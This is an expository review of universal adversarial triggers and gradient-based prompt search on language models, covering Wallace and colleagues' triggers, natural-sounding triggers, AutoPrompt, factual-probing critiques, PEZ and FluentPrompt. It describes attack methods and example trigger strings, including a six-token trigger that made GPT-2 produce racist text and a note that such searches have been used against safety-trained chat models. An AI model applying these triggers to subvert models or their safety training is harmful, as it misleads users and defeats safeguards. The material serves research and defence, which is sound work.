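The search for a three-word trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing these words in front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers had a larger effect, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten. For an ELMo-based model, a single made-up word of four characters lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

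Newer architectures are vulnerable too. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports an attack on DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Five trigger tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%.

### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Both examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs.

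Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of each hypothesis. They found the word using the averaged gradients of two models and also tested it on a third. The word "nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model labeled 99.43% of these examples as contradictions. Neutral examples were also easy to attack, but contradictions were much harder, with accuracy falling by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points across the three models.

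### Reading comprehension and text generation

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, put it inside the trigger, and let the search change only the tokens around it. One trigger surrounded "new york" with punctuation and words such as "where" and "area". They counted the attack as a success only if the model's answer matched the chosen one exactly.

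The table gives the success rates for the model used in the search. It also gives the rates for the false answer alone, and for the false answer among words that often appear near real answers to that type of question.

| Question | False answer alone | With associated words | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
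| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The surrounding tokens also worked with other false answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles", without a new search, raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. Replacing the name in the "who" trigger lowered its success rate from 48.3% to 40.8%.

Text generation needed a different loss, because no single continuation suits every input. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger to raise the probability of about thirty racist statements they had written as targets. Their six-token trigger led a small version of GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. Researchers have since used the same kind of search against chat models with safety training, as Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) note in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*.

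### Why one word can overturn an inference model

"Nobody" works as a trigger largely because of how people made the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that SNLI's hypotheses often reveal the correct label. Paid workers had read a premise, usually a photo caption, and written one hypothesis for each label. They could quickly write a contradiction by adding a negation, by mentioning sleep, which conflicts with almost any activity, or by mentioning a cat, since many of the photos showed dogs. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

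Wallace and colleagues checked whether their triggers exploited these clues. They ranked the words in SNLI by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

which is high when a word appears with a class more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked first of all words for contradiction, and most of the other trigger words were also near the top for the class they pushed the model towards. There were exceptions: "adoptive", a trigger word for neutral, was only at the 27th percentile.

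A ranking shows only a correlation, so they also ran the test in reverse. They chose words with a high PMI for contradiction, without any gradient search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. "No" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. Word counts were enough to find triggers almost as strong as "nobody".

Contradictions may resist attack for either or both of two reasons. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase this overlap for each pair, so it can't exploit the tendency. Consistent with this, when "joyously" made a model misjudge a contradiction, the model almost always called it neutral rather than an entailment. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, instead attribute the resistance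 to words in the hypothesis that give away the label. Contradictions contain more of these words than the other classes do, and they can outweigh one added word.

Verma and Agarwal repeated the attack on ELECTRA-small, a transformer from 2020, with triggers from an older model. Accuracy on entailment examples fell from 90.2% to 25.8%, while random words lowered it only to 71.2%. They then trained the model a little further on 6,000 examples. Half of these contained trigger words, spread evenly across the three classes so that the words no longer indicated a class. Accuracy on attacked entailment examples recovered to 90.1%, which is strong evidence that the weakness came from the data rather than the model's design.

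SNLI still contains these clues. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, again uses "nobody" as an example of a word that signals a contradiction. The problem remains when language models replace human writers, since classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on model-written data, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

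### Why the question-answering triggers work

Word associations explain much less of the SQuAD results. The trigger for "why" questions contains "because", the word most strongly associated with answers to those questions, but it also contains "how", which never appears within four words of a real answer to a "why" question in the data. Wallace and colleagues also tested twenty random sets of strongly associated words for each question type. As the table above shows, even the best set was usually only slightly more effective than the false answer alone.

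A better explanation is that the model selects an answer of the right type, such as a place for a "where" question. To test this, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The model then chose the trigger's answer for 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. Success rates on full questions were below 50%, so the other words in a question evidently give the model some protection.

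Type matching doesn't fully explain why triggers work, because their word order and position also matter. For triggers found using two models together, shuffling the words surrounding the false answer reduced the average success rate from 34.4% to 27.8% on "who" questions and from 31.6% to 1.7% on "why" questions. Moving the "when" trigger from the start of the paragraph to the end reduced its success rate from 39.4% to 13.9%, although the "why" trigger worked slightly better at the end.

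### When the trigger changes the right answer

An attack shows a flaw only if the model's new answer is wrong. If an attacker adds "nobody" before "a woman makes a purchase", a reader could reasonably take the result as a denial that anyone bought anything. The model's switch to "contradiction" would then be defensible.

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) found this problem in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Many of the strongest triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere", which can make a true claim false. To avoid such triggers, the researchers added a second loss from a model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, so the search looked for triggers that misled the fact-checker while keeping the claim's meaning.

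The meaning constraint reduced the number of negations among the 18 leading triggers from eight to one, but it also made the attack much weaker. Without a trigger, the fact-checker's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on supported claims was 0.938. Triggers from the original search, designed to make these claims look refuted, lowered it to 0.060, while triggers from the constrained search lowered it only to 0.702. Much of the original attack's apparent strength may therefore have come from changing the correct answer.

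The same objection applies to "nobody" in SNLI, but it can't explain all the results there, because "tv" and "naked" worked almost as well and don't negate anything.

### Natural-sounding triggers

Most of these triggers are easy to spot with a simple check of word frequency. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews.

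Their own method searches over the input to a text generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers into a plausible phrase. The vector is continuous, so the search can move it in small steps along the classifier's gradient. The vector must stay close to its starting point, because the phrases become less natural further away. The method runs from 256 starting points and picks a final phrase that misleads the classifier and has a low loss under GPT-2, meaning GPT-2 assigns it a high probability.

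Song and colleagues compared this method with the 2019 search. They also tested each method without gradients, by drawing 256 random word sequences or 256 random phrases from the generator and keeping the most damaging one. The table shows accuracy on positive reviews under each attack. Without a trigger, it was 89.0%.

| Trigger length | 2019 search | Best random words | Natural phrase, with gradient | Natural phrase, best random |
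|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 18.9% | 49.2% | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| 5 words | 10.7% | 47.2% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| 8 words | 15.5% | 41.6% | 27.0% | 43.2% |

Natural phrasing made triggers clearly weaker. At three words, the 2019 search found "drown soggy timeout", while the natural method found the much less effective "but neither the". The gradient helped in both cases. But almost any search will find a strong clue when the data contain one, so the gradient was hardly needed on SNLI's entailment examples, where the best of 256 random three-word sequences cut accuracy to 0.36%.

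When raters compared one trigger of each kind, 78% found the new one more natural and 11% found the old one more natural. But when they judged whole texts separately, they called only 44% of texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% of texts with the old triggers and 83% of unaltered texts.

Song and colleagues argue that strength and naturalness are not inherently opposed. Among 256 candidate phrases for one attack, the correlation between remaining accuracy and GPT-2 loss was only −0.08, so a more natural phrase was about as likely to be effective as a less natural one. But the generator produced all of these phrases, so the correlation shows only that choosing among fairly natural phrases sacrifices little strength, and the gap between the two methods remains.

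*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) appears to make natural-sounding triggers about as effective as those from the original 2019 search. Its method uses the same search but allows only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalizes phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One resulting trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The best trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to about 4%, compared with 8.6% for the original search. On negative reviews, the natural triggers were slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 12.1% compared with 9.3%.

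These triggers contain words that openly express an opinion, which the 2019 experiments excluded. A reader who saw "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a glowing review might also be unsure what the reviewer thought. Allowing such words makes strong triggers easy to find. Random sampling found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which reduced accuracy to 11.3%. The results therefore don't show that a natural phrase can work as well as an unnatural one when both must avoid opinion words.

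Arockiaraj and colleagues also tested a more demanding defence than Verma and Agarwal's single round of extra training. For 100 rounds, they attacked the model and then trained it on the triggers they found. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews, but new searches still found triggers that worked about half the time.

Whole sentences can also act as universal triggers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues had a language model propose irrelevant additions to maths problems, without using gradients. They selected three that could follow any problem, including "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, normally got 1.5% of the test problems wrong. For 4.5% of the problems, it gave a wrong answer with at least one of the three additions. The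 effect varies widely between models. When *Chatter Attack* (2026) used the same attack for comparison on school maths problems, accuracy ranged from 76% for one model to almost 100% for another.

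## AutoPrompt: finding prompts that make a model perform a task

AutoPrompt uses the trigger search to find tokens that lead a model to the right answer instead of a wrong one. Shin and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large amount of general text.

Researchers usually get a model to classify film reviews by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on labelled reviews. If the fine-tuned model does well, it's unclear how much of that ability it had beforehand. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors, but the classifier may learn the task by itself. A prompt adds no weights, so Shin and colleagues treat its accuracy as a lower bound on the model's existing ability. A better prompt might reveal more. Other researchers soon disputed this interpretation,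 mainly for tests of factual knowledge.

### The template and the search

AutoPrompt starts from a template that fixes the order of the input text, the trigger tokens and the blank. With the best trigger tokens for RoBERTa, the film review "a real joy." becomes "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. In masked models, the blank is a special mask token. Shin and colleagues tested two of these models, BERT with 110 million weights and RoBERTa with 355 million. The method also works with left-to-right models if the blank is at the end.

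Several label tokens can stand for one answer, and AutoPrompt adds up their probabilities:

p(y | prompt) = Σ_{w in V_y} p(blank = w | prompt)

Here V_y is the set of label tokens for answer y. If the label tokens for "positive" are "marvelous" and "wonderful", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.05, then "positive" gets 0.09.

The search has six steps:

1. Fill every trigger position with the mask token.
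2. Run a forward and a backward pass on a batch of training examples to get the average gradient at one trigger position.
3. Score the whole vocabulary with the linear estimate and keep the best k tokens as the candidate set.
4. Try each candidate in that position on a second batch of examples, and keep the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability.
5. Measure this prompt on development data, which are labelled examples that the search doesn't use to choose swaps.
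6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then return the prompt that did best on the development data in any round.

Because all the candidates in step 3 compete for the same position, AutoPrompt can use the shorter form of the linear estimate. Shin and colleagues write it in terms of log probability rather than loss, which means that the highest scores are the best:

V_cand = top-k over w in V of  e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

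AutoPrompt uses the gradient at the chosen position's embedding. It changes one token at a time, while the 2019 trigger search goes through all the positions in each round.

Testing candidates on the second batch makes it less likely that one wins only because it suits the examples used to compute the gradient. The development data are useful for a similar reason. A swap that helps on one batch may hurt in general, so the last prompt isn't necessarily the best. In the example commands that Shin and colleagues published with their code, the sentiment search tests 100 candidates in each of 180 rounds, and the fact search tests 10 in each of 1,000 rounds.

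### Choosing the label tokens

When the task is to recall a fact, the label token is the answer, such as "Florence". Labels such as "entailment" and "neutral" have no equally obvious token, so Shin and colleagues choose tokens for them automatically, in two steps.

They first run the model on training examples and collect the vector h that it computes at the blank, just before it turns this vector into word probabilities. They train a logistic classifier to predict the correct answer from h. The classifier learns a vector c_y and a constant β_y for each answer, and its probabilities are

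p(y | h) ∝ exp(h · c_y + β_y)

In the second step, AutoPrompt replaces h in the classifier with the output embedding of each word w, o_w, which the masked model multiplies with h to score w as a filler. The substitution is possible because o_w has the same number of dimensions as h. The words that the classifier assigns most confidently to an answer become that answer's label tokens.

Suppose the classifier's vector is (2, 0) for "positive" and (−2, 0) for "negative", with both constants at zero. A word whose output embedding is (1.5, 0.3), perhaps "marvelous", gets a probability of 0.998 for "positive". A neutral word at (0.1, 2.0) gets 0.60, and "worse" at (−1.2, 0.4) gets 0.01. The method would pick "marvelous" for positive reviews and "worse" for negative ones.

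The label tokens actually chosen for sentiment were mostly sensible. RoBERTa's positive tokens included "marvelous", "wonderful" and "philanthrop", and its negative ones included "worse" and "incompetence". For inference, BERT's tokens for contradiction were "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", similar to the strongest trigger on SNLI. Its tokens for entailment were "Agency" and two word fragments, and its tokens for neutral were all fragments.

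Using three label tokens per answer instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. The number of trigger tokens made little difference.

### Sentiment and inference

Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They compared it with their hand-written "this movie was" prompt, with fine-tuning, and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

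| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Linear probe | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 96.7% |

RoBERTa could evidently recognise sentiment without any change to its weights. But the comparison with the hand-written prompt doesn't isolate the benefit of better wording. Shin and colleagues wrote a single prompt with one label token per answer, while AutoPrompt had training data, a choice of settings and up to five label tokens per answer. Extra label tokens alone could add 10 points for RoBERTa, so they may account for much of AutoPrompt's 6-point lead.

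For natural language inference, AutoPrompt uses SICK-E, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs. More than half of the pairs are neutral, so the paper also uses a version with three equally common classes and another with only contradiction and entailment.

| Method | Full dataset | Three balanced classes | Two balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 56.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 62.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
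| BERT, linear probe | 68.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 65.0% | 69.3% | 87.3% |
| RoBERTa, linear probe | 72.6% | 49.4% | 91.1% |

On the full dataset, AutoPrompt was only 6 to 8 points better than always answering "neutral", and the linear probes beat it. With three balanced classes, it did much better than the probes but still much worse than fine-tuning. Contradiction was the easiest class. RoBERTa was right 84.9% of the time when it answered "contradiction", compared with 65.1% for "entailment" and 57.3% for "neutral". Shin and colleagues suggest that prompts work best for ideas that ordinary words express easily, which would fit the odd label tokens for the other two classes.

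#### Small training sets

In the corrected version of their paper, Shin and colleagues also compare AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, repeating each test ten times. On film reviews, the two methods had similar average accuracy with BERT, but fine-tuning sometimes failed badly. With RoBERTa, AutoPrompt was substantially better on hundreds to thousands of examples. On natural language inference, AutoPrompt matched fine-tuning with BERT and clearly beat it with RoBERTa.

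Shin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning faces an initial difficulty in turning a fill-in-the-blank model into a classifier, whereas a prompt keeps the original task. That would explain why AutoPrompt's advantage over fine-tuning appears when data are scarce, although AutoPrompt scored less well in later few-shot comparisons with other search methods.

#### Where the search failed

In early tests, neither AutoPrompt nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance on QQP, where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, or on RTE, another inference dataset. Shin and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that BERT can't recognise a paraphrase, because a prompt's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the model knows.

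The AutoPrompt paper also reports that the search is sometimes brittle, because it greedily takes the best swap at each step in a very large space of phrases. The search needs labelled data, and its prompts are hard to interpret. When one answer dominates the training data, the search often finds a prompt that makes this answer more likely for every input. Balancing the training data can help. This bias towards the most common answer became central to the dispute over fact recall.

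### Recalling facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) proposed that language models might store facts in a way that people could query like a database. Its benchmark, LAMA, turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. LAMA provides one hand-written prompt per relation, which for this fact gives "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. Shin and colleagues used a part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each.

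AutoPrompt searched for a separate prompt for each relation, using at most 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which were in the test set. Each prompt was the subject, followed by five or seven trigger tokens and then the blank. To keep the search from putting common answers into the prompt, AutoPrompt banned proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data.

Shin and colleagues mainly measured precision-at-1, the share of facts for which the model's most probable filler is the correct object. With seven trigger tokens, AutoPrompt scored 43.3% on BERT, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written prompts and 34.1% for LPAQA, the best earlier method that used one prompt per relation. LPAQA finds prompts by mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing. AutoPrompt also scored about 4 points higher than a version of LPAQA that averages the predictions of up to 30 prompts. Shin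 and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

The average combines very different results across relations. For place of birth, the hand-written prompt "was born in" scored 21.1%, against 19.9% for AutoPrompt's. For "is the capital of", the hand-written prompt scored 73.9% and AutoPrompt's 40.2%. AutoPrompt's largest gains came on relations where the hand-written prompt almost never worked. On citizenship, for example, the score rose from 0% to 46.7%.

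The citizenship prompt failed because its wording, "is [blank] citizen", calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", while the benchmark expects "Norway". LPAQA's ordinary phrase "is a citizen of" scored 41.5%, so most of this gain can be achieved with a grammatical prompt and no gradient search.

### Reading a fact from a sentence

Shin and colleagues also tested relation extraction, in which the model receives a sentence that states the fact before it fills in the blank. With AutoPrompt, BERT gave the correct object 90.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a 2017 model trained specifically for relation extraction.

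BERT might already have learned many of these facts, so the AutoPrompt paper replaced the correct object in each test sentence with a random one. For example, a sentence about an actor born in Yokohama was changed to give Yorkshire as his birthplace, and "Yorkshire" became the correct answer. The paper also searched for new prompts on similarly altered data. BERT's score fell to 56.4%, while the specialised model's barely changed, at 58.8%. RoBERTa's fell from 60.3% to 29.0%. Given a sentence that placed the guitarist Alex Lifeson in Aerosmith instead of his real band, Rush, RoBERTa answered "Kiss".

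Much of the original 90.7% thus did not depend on information in the sentence. Shin and colleagues attribute it to background knowledge, but some may have come from guessing common answers, since random replacements make those guesses less often right.

### Do the prompts recall facts or learn them?

Treating AutoPrompt's score as a lower bound assumes that the prompt supplies none of the facts. That assumption isn't entirely safe, because a prompt can pick up which answers are common. It can do this even though five tokens can't list the birthplaces of hundreds of people, and learning where Dante was born doesn't reveal where John Donne was.

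#### Guessing from the training data

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, checked how many of the test facts someone could guess from AutoPrompt's training data alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for a relation was right 17.3% of the time. In the "continent" relation, for instance, 72% of the facts have the answer "Antarctica". A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. It learned that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

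Zhong and colleagues then tested whether a prompt search could exploit these patterns. They replaced BERT's token embeddings with random numbers, which removed what the model knew about individual words. AutoPrompt still found a prompt that got 57.5% of the continent facts right, entirely by producing the most common answer. When they randomised all of BERT's weights, AutoPrompt scored 0%, although their own soft-prompt method still got about 20%.

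The 0% result doesn't rule out that AutoPrompt's prompts carry information from the training data, because a search can do more with a trained model than with a random one. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer for more than 95% of test subjects. The prompt for "position held" was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" every time. The prompt for occupation contained "politicians" and usually produced "politician", so banning the exact answers from the prompt was evidently not enough to prevent this.

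To see how much this affected the scores, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the name-based classifier or either of two BERT models, one partly and one fully randomised, could predict it after training on the same data. The table shows precision-at-1 for the original BERT. AutoPrompt's overall score is slightly lower than the one Shin and colleagues reported for five tokens, probably because the vocabularies differ.

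| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. For athletes' positions, it got all 397 easy facts right and none of the 555 hard ones, which is what would happen if it always answered "midfielder". On hard facts about people's native languages, it scored 48.9%, below the hand-written prompt's 64.4%.

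For some relations, the search did seem to bring out stored facts. Its prompts got 39.5% of the hard facts about which category something belongs to right, compared with 29.3% for the hand-written prompt. On citizenship, they got 43.1% of the hard ones right, compared with 31.9% for LPAQA.

The split between easy and hard facts only roughly separates guesses from knowledge. BERT may well have learned an easy fact, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some hard facts might be guessable in ways they didn't test. But if the search mainly revealed hidden knowledge, we would expect a gain of more than 2.4 points on the hard facts.

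#### Changing the answers

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem by changing the test. They built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA in which each relation's answers all appear equally often. The five most common answers cover about 48% of the facts in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI.

BERT's answers changed little on WIKI-UNI. With the hand-written prompts, the five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its responses, and precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. For hand-written, mined and AutoPrompt prompts alike, the distributions of answers on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations.

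Cao and colleagues also replaced the subject with a mask token, so that BERT's input contained only the prompt. Its answers were still similar to those it gave with real subjects, correlating above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They concluded that BERT's answers are mostly guesses, guided only moderately by the subject.

They then compared the subject-free answers with LAMA's correct answers using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Prompts with lower divergence had higher precision. Divergence was 12.27 for hand-written prompts, 10.40 for mined ones and 10.27 for AutoPrompt, and precision was 30.4%, 39.5% and 40.4% respectively. Some of the better prompts expressed the wrong relation. For the place where someone worked, "was born in" scored 40.3% and "used to work in" scored 11.0%.

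Cao and colleagues argue from this that searches for better prompts have instead found prompts that fit the benchmark's answers. Their evidence about AutoPrompt is weaker than that of Zhong and colleagues, because a prompt could both match the common answers and draw out more facts, and three averages aren't enough to separate the two effects. The large drop on WIKI-UNI also occurred with hand-written prompts, which no one had fitted to training data, so part of the bias comes from BERT itself.

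Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, measured how much the search adds to this bias. They masked the subject and calculated the entropy of BERT's top ten answers, which is about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely and lower when some are more likely than others. The entropy averaged 2.08 for hand-written prompts and 1.90 for AutoPrompt. The bias also affected BERT's errors. Among facts that BERT got wrong, the correlation between the correct answer's rank with the subject present and its rank with the subject masked was 0.42 for AutoPrompt and 0.26 for hand-written prompts.

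#### Removing the bias

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tried to remove the bias and see what remained. They ran the model with a mask token in place of the subject and recorded its final vector at the blank. They subtracted this from the vector computed with the real subject, then converted the difference into word scores as usual. This should largely cancel the boost that the prompt gives certain words whatever the subject is. With this correction, for example, BERT's answer for the religion of Albanians changes from "Christian" to "Muslim".

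The model can choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a place of birth. The table shows precision-at-1 for the smaller BERT model.

| Prompt | LAMA, original | LAMA, bias removed | WIKI-UNI, original | WIKI-UNI, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |

Before the bias was subtracted, AutoPrompt led by about 7 points on LAMA, compared with 11 or 12 in the original test, where the hand-written prompts had probably lost many points by producing the wrong type of answer. Subtracting the bias reduced the lead on LAMA to 1 point. On WIKI-UNI, AutoPrompt had hardly any lead even before the correction. After the correction, AutoPrompt was 2.6 points ahead on LAMA with a larger BERT and 4.6 points behind with RoBERTa.

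On LAMA, most of the correct answers that the correction changed to wrong ones were answers the prompt favoured. Xu and colleagues treat these as lucky guesses, but BERT may have known some of them, in which case the correction lowers its score too much. The balanced dataset largely avoids this problem. The correction raised every score there, so the bias had also made BERT miss facts it knew.

Xu and colleagues still think that language models could serve as knowledge bases, based on two results. BERT was right for 24.7% of WIKI-UNI facts, whereas always giving the answer that AutoPrompt's prompt favours would be right for only 1.7% of them, compared with 13.5% of LAMA facts. Llama 2 7B, a larger left-to-right model from 2023, reached 31.9% on WIKI-UNI with corrected hand-written prompts. However, the evidence counts against the narrower claim that AutoPrompt's higher score on LAMA revealed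 many facts that hand-written prompts had missed.

#### What would count as knowing a fact

Even an unbiased prompt would miss some facts. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested many wordings of each fact and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. This supports the idea that a prompt can underestimate a model, but it also means that searching for one prompt per relation can't measure everything the model has stored.

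A correct answer to one wording of a prompt may not show that a model knows a fact. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists studies in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers paraphrased or negated a statement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, but it knows the fact only if it can recall it across different phrasings and in both directions, from subject to object and back. AutoPrompt searches for a single wording that works in one direction, so a correct answer shows at most that the model has encoded the fact. It doesn't show even that if the model could have guessed the answer from the subject's name or the usual answers for that relation.

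## Optimising continuous vectors and turning them back into tokens

AutoPrompt keeps the prompt as real tokens throughout the search and uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to test. Methods based on continuous relaxation instead replace the choice of a token with something gradient descent can adjust, such as a free vector or a set of weights over the vocabulary. These methods don't need to test a list of candidates at every step, but they must eventually turn the vector or weights back into tokens, which may raise the loss.

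### Projected gradient descent

The simplest method converts the vector after every step. Let p be the vector at one prompt position, η the step size, and Proj the projection, which returns the nearest token embedding. The update is

p ← Proj( p − η ∇L(p) )

In the earlier four-token example, the embeddings are a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (3, 0) and d = (0.5, 0.2), and the loss at (x, y) is (x − 1)² + y². The best token is b, with a loss of zero. At a, the gradient is (−2, 0), so a step of size 0.1 moves the vector to (0.2, 0). This point is 0.2 away from a and 0.36 away from d, the next nearest token, so the projection returns a. Every later step repeats this one, so the search never leaves a.

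Other step sizes give very different results:

| Step size | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a → a | stays at a, loss 1 |
| 0.2 | a → d → d | stays at d, loss 0.29 |
| 0.3 | a → d → b | reaches b, loss 0 |
| 1.1 | a → c → a | alternates between losses of 1 and 4 |

In projected descent, each step must be long enough to reach another token's region, but not so long that it overshoots. Wen and colleagues found that good step sizes vary greatly from model to model. In their text experiments, they tried step sizes of 1, 3 and 10 for projected methods and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for their own method, PEZ.

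### PEZ

PEZ (short for "Hard Prompts made EaZy") saves the small steps that projection would otherwise erase. It keeps a free vector p, but computes the gradient at the nearest token, q:

q = Proj(p),  p ← p − η ∇L(q)

The model therefore runs only on real tokens, and the final prompt is the projection of p. With a step size of 0.1, the example now works out as follows:

| Updates | Free vector p | Nearest token q | Loss at q |
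|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | a | 1 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0) | a | 1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | d | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.04) | d | 0.29 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.08) | d | 0.29 |
| 5 | (0.7, −0.12) | b | 0 |

The first two updates use the gradient at a and together move the vector into d's region. Three updates with the gradient at d then move it to b, where the gradient is zero and the search stops. In a real vocabulary, the gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero at any token, so the vector keeps moving and the search has to store the best prompt found so far. Wen and colleagues checked the prompt on held-out examples every 100 steps.

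The idea comes from networks whose weights can take only two values. Such networks train better if training keeps a precise copy of each weight and rounds it only for the forward pass. This is a form of the straight-through trick, which runs the model on a discrete choice but updates a continuous quantity as if there had been no rounding. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) points out that the resulting gradient is generally biased, because the backward pass differentiates a different computation from the one the forward pass performs.

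The table shows this bias at (0.6, −0.08), where the loss would fall if y rose towards zero. PEZ instead lowers y to −0.12, because it uses the slope at d, where y is positive. This does no harm here, but in a large vocabulary p may be far from q, and the slope at q may then be a poor guide to how p should move.

### Adding noise and a fluency term

FluentPrompt, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, introduced, keeps the projection after every step but adds random noise before it:

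p ← Proj( p − η ∇E(p) + √(2ηβ) · z )

Here z is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and β, which falls from 1 to 0.0001 over the search, controls the amount of noise. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the noise initially has a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each direction. That is more than twice the length of the gradient step, so the vector often lands closer to d or b than to a. By the end, the standard deviation is below 0.005 and the method behaves like ordinary projected descent. Gradient steps with this kind of noise are called Langevin dynamics, and they produce a range of good solutions instead of one.

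The function E combines two goals:

E = λ_task · (task loss) + λ_fluency · (−log p(prompt))

The second term measures fluency. It is small when the model assigns high probability to the prompt's wording, so minimising it makes the prompts more readable. The two weights add up to 1, and the best fluency weight was 0.003 or 0.01.

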